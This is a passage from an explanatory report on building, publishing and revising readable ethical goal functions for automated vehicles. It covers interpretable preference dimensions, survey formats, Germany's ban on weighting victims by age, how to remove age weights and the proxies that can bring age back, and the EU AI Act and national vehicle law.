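4. Have it compare options on each dimension, and turn the comparisons into scores with a logit model.
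5. Find the direction in the embedding that best predicts each dimension's scores.

A new option then gets ten readable values instead of 4,096 unreadable ones, and an ordinary logit can estimate a weight for each.

The test used everyday moral dilemmas, with 20 choices per person. Among 153 people who gave only choices, the named dimensions predicted held-back answers 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline because they discard nearly everything in the embedding. The named dimensions also predicted at least as well as a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options vary most. This result is useful for small surveys because the interpretable model was no less accurate than an uninterpretable one of the same size.

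However, the named dimensions captured only about 15 percent of the variation between dilemmas, and even the best possible ten dimensions would have captured only about 26 percent. Much of the remaining variation may come from irrelevant wording, but not necessarily all of it. One of the ten named dimensions was informality, which few people would knowingly put in a goal function.

After each choice, other participants saw in plain language what the model had inferred about them and could reject or change it. Rejecting wrong inferences raised accuracy on the dilemmas by 4.5 points, and re-rating them raised it by 2.3. In a parallel study about films, rejecting inferences didn't improve accuracy (the change was −0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes. People's approval of a readable summary is therefore poor evidence that the summary is accurate.

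*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used 15 such dimensions to describe what 2,387 people wanted from a language model's responses, then calculated who would gain and lose under different ways of combining those preferences. The researchers chose the dimensions for ease of presentation and do not claim that 15 are enough. Their caution seems right, because in *From Weights to Words* 15 dimensions covered only 6 percent of the variation between language model responses. The calculation could miss large losses to someone who cares about the other 94 percent.

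#### Dimensions learned from people's judgments

The method in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) learns a few directions from people's votes on statements and leaves the embedding model unchanged. The method works with a linear map, so the embedding must already contain information about preferences. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network made the results 4.1 percent worse on ordinary data and 14.6 percent worse on a deliberately hard test, apparently because the network overfitted. The learned directions have no names, so someone would still have to work out what each one measures.

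*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) groups scenarios by how people judged them, then identifies features that describe the groups. In the study, 101 people chose to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 short scenarios. These covered six kinds of action, such as stealing or killing to protect someone. For each kind, software groups the scenarios that drew similar patterns of judgment into "moral contexts". A language model lists yes-or-no features that distinguish the contexts, and a readable model learns how strongly each feature points to each context. The readable model then assigns a new scenario to a context, and the predicted judgment is the most common one in that context.

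This matched the majority judgment about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent when the researchers asked language models directly. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33 percent, so the comparison mostly shows that the small open models they used were bad at the task when asked directly.

Their worked example also shows the danger in the first step. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards a barn late at night. The extracted features include "armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger is armed or attacking anyone. The phrase may refer to the farmer, but if it refers to the stranger, the language model invented the most important fact in the case. The winning context scored 1.02 and the runner-up 0.74, so one false feature could decide the outcome. A reader who checked only the weights would not notice the error.

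#### Choice models that take images

A choice model can handle pictures in a similar way. An image network reduces each picture to a few numbers, z_k, and the model adds them to the listed attributes:

V = Σ_j β_j x_j + Σ_k γ_k z_k

This lets the model respond to things nobody listed, such as a crowded pavement. It also brings back the identifiability problem of hybrid models. A picture of a crash shows how badly someone is hurt, so the image network can capture some of the effect of physical harm and leave the published weight on harm too small. The network can also learn from skin colour or clothing. For a goal function, it seems safer to use the image network only to estimate named attributes, and to let only those attributes affect the score.

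### Text, drawings and animations

Pictures could also make long tasks easier, because respondents can take in a child, a wheelchair and a crosswalk at a glance. But the format may change what they value. Gros and colleagues showed traffic scenarios to 103 people as black-and-white drawings and to 101 others as 3D animations, both with a written description. Participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5.

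The clearest difference was in damage to the car in everyday situations, which averaged 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. The pedestrian's moral responsibility in critical situations rose from 3.12 with drawings to 3.55 with animations. Physical harm, vulnerability and social status also scored somewhat higher with animations. Those differences are less certain than the paper's tests suggest. The published test statistic for physical harm is far too large for one score per person, so the analysis must have treated each person's ratings of several scenarios as if they came from different people. The averages for vulnerability in the text don't match those in the tables.

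The researchers conclude that animations make people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with minimising harm. The drop for car damage fits this, although in critical situations car damage was rated slightly higher with animations (2.34 against 2.01). The rise for responsibility fits less well, since blaming a pedestrian does nothing to reduce harm. The two groups took part about a year apart, and the formats differed in colour, detail, depth and movement, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

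Participants found the animated scenarios more relevant to automated driving (75 percent of answers, against 62 percent for drawings) and were more likely to consider the list of attributes complete. Animations may help people understand a scene, but they may also make ordinary traffic look dangerous, which would explain why so many people called the non-critical scenarios critical.

None of this shows how format affects trade-offs, because the participants rated attributes one at a time and the later choice experiment used only text. A direct test would randomly assign people to the same choice tasks in text, drawings or animations and compare the trade-off ratios. The designer would have to account for differences in what each format conveys. An animation can't display trauma that lasts for years, and it gives a pedestrian a sex, a build and clothes that a written task can leave out. The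 designer could use a plain drawing for the visible attributes and text for the rest, and vary the incidental features at random to measure their influence.

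## Publishing the function, answering objections and revising it

Outsiders can examine a goal function only if its developer publishes enough for them to repeat the work. For a choice model, readers need to know the weights, how uncertain they are, which outcomes the respondents compared and whether the vehicle uses the weights. A learned model has no short list of weights, so its developer has to give people ways to test it.

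### What to publish

| | Choice model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The list and its levels, how the developer chose them, and every attribute dropped along the way | The same, plus any images or text the model receives |
| Survey | Who took part, the exact tasks and instructions, and the anonymised answers | The same, plus any other training data |
| Function | Every weight, the zero point of each attribute, and the covariance matrix of the estimates | The trained network in a form that outsiders can run, with its training code |
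| Accuracy | Results on new people and new tasks, next to the noise ceiling | The same, next to the results of the best readable model |
| Failures | Reversed weights, dominated choices, and combinations that no respondent saw | A test suite, every case that failed, and how the developer searched for failures |
| Access | Records of the attributes and scores behind disputed decisions | The same, plus unlimited private queries for auditors |

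(A hybrid needs both columns, and a count of the decisions that its learned part changes.)

Gros and colleagues cover much of the first column. They publish their dataset in an online repository, charts of the correlations between the estimates, and every weight with its standard error. But they do not tabulate the weights of the simplified models whose accuracy they report.

Outsiders also need to confirm that a machine runs the published function. *AllotNet* describes a simple way to do this. Nowak's software comes with eight worked cases, and any program that runs the model has to reproduce their moral scores to within 0.0001. A vehicle regulator could use the same method with several hundred cases, kept secret because a manufacturer that knew them in advance could program in the right answers.

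Nowak has withheld both the weights and the ethical criteria to avoid influencing future participants. Before the first session, he published a cryptographic fingerprint of the survey's specification. When the embargo ends in August 2030, readers can use it to verify that early version and see what he changed later. This arrangement is reasonable for research, but not for a function already in use, because people would be subject to weights they weren't allowed to see. The developer of such a function could publish the current weights and keep only the next survey's tasks secret until that survey is over.

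### The age weights and the German ban

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving. Its 20 guidelines, published in June 2017, rule out any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. A 2021 act made this rule binding. According to the Library of Congress (2021), an accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If harm to life is unavoidable, it must not weight people by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

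Gros and colleagues' function breaks this rule. In their critical model, harming an adult of 20 to 49 scores 1.77 lower than harming someone of 80 or older, while speeding lowers the score by only 1.24. If two manoeuvres would cause the same severe injury, the vehicle would speed through a residential area to hit the older person instead of the younger one. A reader can find this problem by comparing the two numbers. To fix it, the developer can give all four age levels the same weight. The vehicle would then keep to the speed limit whichever of the two people was in its path.

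The German ban concerns threats to life, so it may not apply to the non-critical model, in which nobody suffers more than a minor injury. Age matters less in that model, where the weights for a child and someone aged 80 or older differ by 0.32. A developer who accepts the commission's reasoning would probably remove the age weights from both models anyway.

#### What the developer has to estimate again

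In a weighted sum, the other weights already describe trade-offs between victims of the same age, so the developer can delete the age weights and keep the rest. This is better than refitting the model to the same answers without age. The respondents saw the ages and used them, so if age varied together with another attribute, that attribute's new weight will absorb some of the effect of age.

Suppose a lasting trauma has a weight of −1 and harming a child rather than an adult also has a weight of −1 (the numbers here are invented). In half the tasks, option A traumatises a child and option B involves an adult and no trauma. In the other half, both options involve adults and only A causes a trauma. The logit formula predicts that 12 percent will choose A in the first kind of task and 27 percent in the second, which is 19 percent overall. If the analyst removes age from the data, the two kinds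 of task look identical, and the analyst has to give trauma a weight of −1.42 to match the overall 19 percent.

If running a red light has a weight of −1.2, the refitted vehicle will run one to prevent a trauma, but a vehicle whose age weight was deleted without refitting will not. The refitted formula has no term for age, yet the respondents' concern for children still changes the decision. If children are more likely than adults to be traumatised, the inflated trauma weight also restores some of the protection that the developer meant to remove.

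A reader with the covariance matrix can estimate this shift without the survey answers. Let b_t and b_c be the weights on trauma and on harming a child, s_t and s_c their standard errors, and r the correlation between the two estimates. Refitting with b_c fixed at zero changes the trauma weight to approximately

b_t − r (s_t / s_c) b_c

In the example, with equal numbers of answers to the two kinds of task, r is −0.59 and s_t / s_c is 0.59. The formula gives −1.35, close to the exact value of −1.42.

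In Gros and colleagues' non-critical model, the estimates for harming a child and for severe trauma correlate at 0.77, so a refit could change the trauma weight considerably. Readers can't calculate the size of that change from their tables, because the four age weights have no fixed zero point.

If the model gives responsibility less weight when the victim is a child, a developer who deletes the age weights also has to replace the separate lists of weights with one, and any way of averaging them is a new moral decision. In either case, the developer must repeat the dominance checks and measure accuracy again. Accuracy will probably fall, because the respondents did take age into account. The drop reflects how far the developer has deliberately departed from their choices, so it isn't a reason to restore the weights.

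Deletion also can't change what the respondents had in mind. They may have judged a lasting trauma worse for a child, who would live with it for longer, and a weighted sum blends that judgment into the general weight on trauma. The most thorough repair is a new survey that tells respondents the vehicle does not know anyone's age.

#### How age can return through other attributes

Gros and colleagues' classification lists age as a component of the attributes fair innings, perceived vulnerability and social status. Their experiment used only fair innings. If a developer later added vulnerability, for instance to protect wheelchair users, this could bring age back into the function. In Germany, a vulnerability attribute might also be illegal, since the ban covers physical constitution as well as age.

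Age can also enter through the model that turns a scene into attribute levels. The people who label its training data may call an adult who runs into the road fully responsible, but call a child who does the same a victim of circumstances. In the non-critical model, that difference in responsibility is worth 0.68, more than twice the 0.32 difference between a child and someone aged 80 or older. Labelling scenes this way could therefore give children a larger advantage than the one the developer removed.

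It is harder to decide whether a vehicle may use age to predict injuries. The same impact is more likely to kill a person of 85 than one of 30, and a vehicle that ignored this would be worse at avoiding deaths. Using age to predict an injury seems different from using it to value a life, but the summary of the German act does not make clear whether the ban allows it. The developer should at least disclose which predictions depend on age. A tester can check this by changing only a person's apparent age in recorded scenes and seeing which attribute levels change. Crash data might justify a difference in physical harm, but not in blame.

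### The same repair in a learned model

Let V(a, x) be the score of an outcome with a victim of age a and other attributes x. In a weighted sum without interactions, V(a, x) = w_a + g(x). Entering the same age for every victim, whether that of a child or 80, then adds the same amount to every score, so the vehicle makes the same decisions as it would without the age weights.

A network's score need not split up like this. If the network learned that responsibility matters less for children, telling it that everyone is a child makes it discount responsibility for adults too. The developer could instead average over the ages:

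V̄(x) = Σ_a q_a V(a, x)

The result no longer depends on the victim's age, but it depends on the shares q_a, which somebody has to choose. Some of the averaged scores may also be for combinations missing from the training data, such as a child of a particular age suffering a particular kind of harm.

Retraining the network without age has the same defect as refitting the choice model, but the defect is harder to detect in a network. A reader can compare a choice model's weights before and after refitting, but a network can combine several inputs into a substitute for age, for example by treating a severe trauma to a blameless person as a sign that the victim is a child. If the network receives camera images, height and clothing reveal age almost directly.

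The best protection against other attributes standing in for age is a survey in which age varies independently of them. The other attributes then carry no information about age, and refitting a choice model without age does little more than shrink all its weights slightly. If the survey is already over, the developer can train a second model to guess the victim's age from the remaining inputs. If it succeeds, a substitute for age exists, though the network may not use it. With six attributes, the developer can also compare the retrained network with the averaged one on all 1,024 combinations of the other five, and look closely at those where the two rank outcomes differently.

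AllotNet's "clean mode", which sets the group and similarity weights to zero, is a real example of estimating a bias and then deleting it. Nowak first checked that the model could detect such biases in simulated people, reasoning that nobody can show a bias is gone from a model that had no way to express it. Clean mode has nothing to remove for actual households, because the component that converts their records supplies no group feature. But that component does use displacement and remoteness, which in some countries may be closely related to ethnicity. Only a comparison of scores across groups of real households would show whether this matters.

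### Should a survey majority decide?

The conflict over age had appeared before Gros and colleagues' survey. *Should driverless cars be utilitarian or egalitarian?* (Symons, 2025) describes an experiment at Osnabrück University in which 189 people faced crash dilemmas. Participants tended to favour younger people over older ones, which the researchers noted contradicted the German commission's norms. The researchers recommended that policymakers explain those norms to the public and be prepared to revise them if the public rejects them.

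Many people will find that last step alarming. A survey can show that most respondents would sacrifice an older person to save a younger one, but being in the majority doesn't give them the right to have a machine do it.

The majority's preference can also depend on how researchers ask about it. For the British study *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus to inform an ethical goal function. They found broad support for protecting all road users equally. But people may well endorse equality as a principle and then depart from it when they have to choose between two victims. Gros and colleagues noticed a similar gap between what their respondents said about age and what they chose. Participants in the British workshops strongly suggested that the vehicle should always obey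 traffic rules, while survey respondents thought it should break a rule rather than injure someone. Reed and colleagues suspect that some differences arose because people understood the scenarios differently.

These are good reasons not to install estimated weights unchanged, but weaker reasons not to estimate them, because a legislature can read the weights and debate them. It can remove age as a factor, limit the penalty for breaking traffic rules and ask why environmental damage counts for as much as it does.

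The survey is useful even if legislators can overrule any weight, because the vehicle needs a number for how much distress would justify briefly entering a bus lane, and no statute or moral principle fixes one. Without a survey, an engineer would probably choose the number, and few people would know. This argument depends on someone having the authority to change the weights and using it, since publishing the weights and inviting comments is not deliberation if the manufacturer changes nothing.

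### Revising the function

Gros and colleagues propose to keep a goal function up to date with a socio-technological feedback loop, which consists of four connected loops:

- **Governance** sets the legal and moral limits and adapts them as expectations change.
- **Design** turns public preferences into rules for the vehicle, including the weights.
- **Development** builds the system and verifies that it meets the design and the law.
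- **Operation** adapts the system to its setting and reports problems to the other loops.

In the age example, researchers working on the design would discover the age weights, and a legislature would forbid them. Engineers would then delete the weights and repeat the checks. Once the vehicles were on the road, their records would show whether age was again affecting decisions through the predictions of harm or blame.

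So far, researchers have tried only parts of this. The Dutch survey produced weights, and the British project produced broad principles but no weights. In December 2025, Gros and colleagues described the next step as simulations in which people see what the vehicle decides and why, then judge whether it acted acceptably. Reed and colleagues had also recommended simulations. Neither project has put a function into a vehicle, collected complaints about it and revised the weights in response.

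Explanations can lead people to accept even wrong decisions, so the simulations will need a control group that judges the vehicle's decisions without hearing the explanations. Approval ratings also don't provide new weights. If many people reject decisions that involve responsibility, the developer still has to run new choice tasks to learn whether the weight on responsibility is too large or should depend on something else, such as age.

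Each revision should include a record of who approved it and which decisions differ from the previous version. The developer should keep every old test and rerun it for each revision. Otherwise, a routine update to the injury predictions could bring back a preference that a legislature had banned years earlier.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main rules on automated vehicles in the EU, Germany or Great Britain demands a readable goal function.

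The EU's AI Act comes closest. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, give information that helps to explain its output. An opaque network with post hoc explanations might well satisfy these requirements. Article 14 also requires human oversight. Nobody can supervise a vehicle's swerve while it happens, so the most useful oversight would be when someone approves the weights.

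An EU amendment adopted in July 2026, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public assistance, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Articles 13 and 14 will not start applying to cars on either date. Vehicle law falls under Section B of Annex I, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles, not including 13 and 14, apply to products in that section. The amendment's preamble states that the separate laws on those products will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course" but gives no date. However, the EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain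 a ban similar to Germany's on weighting people by personal characteristics.

A system like AllotNet would come under Articles 13 and 14 if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for aid. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private operator could avoid the duties by leaving an old function as it is.

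Most of the information the Act requires goes to deployers and authorities. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The public has only a limited right to information, mainly through a register of high-risk systems, according to code.europa.eu's *Transparency towards Stakeholders*. Article 86 also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with Annex III systems, but this does not help a pedestrian hit by a car.

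In Germany, a manufacturer seeking approval for an autonomous vehicle must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios. The German ordinance, as reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, also lets the authority request anything else it needs for the approval, which could include the goal function's weights. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer could meet that standard with an opaque function.

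The German ban on weighting by age gives manufacturers a practical reason to use a readable goal function. The authority can check a choice model by looking for age weights and comparing them, but to check a neural network it would have to test whether any combination of the other inputs acts as a proxy for age.
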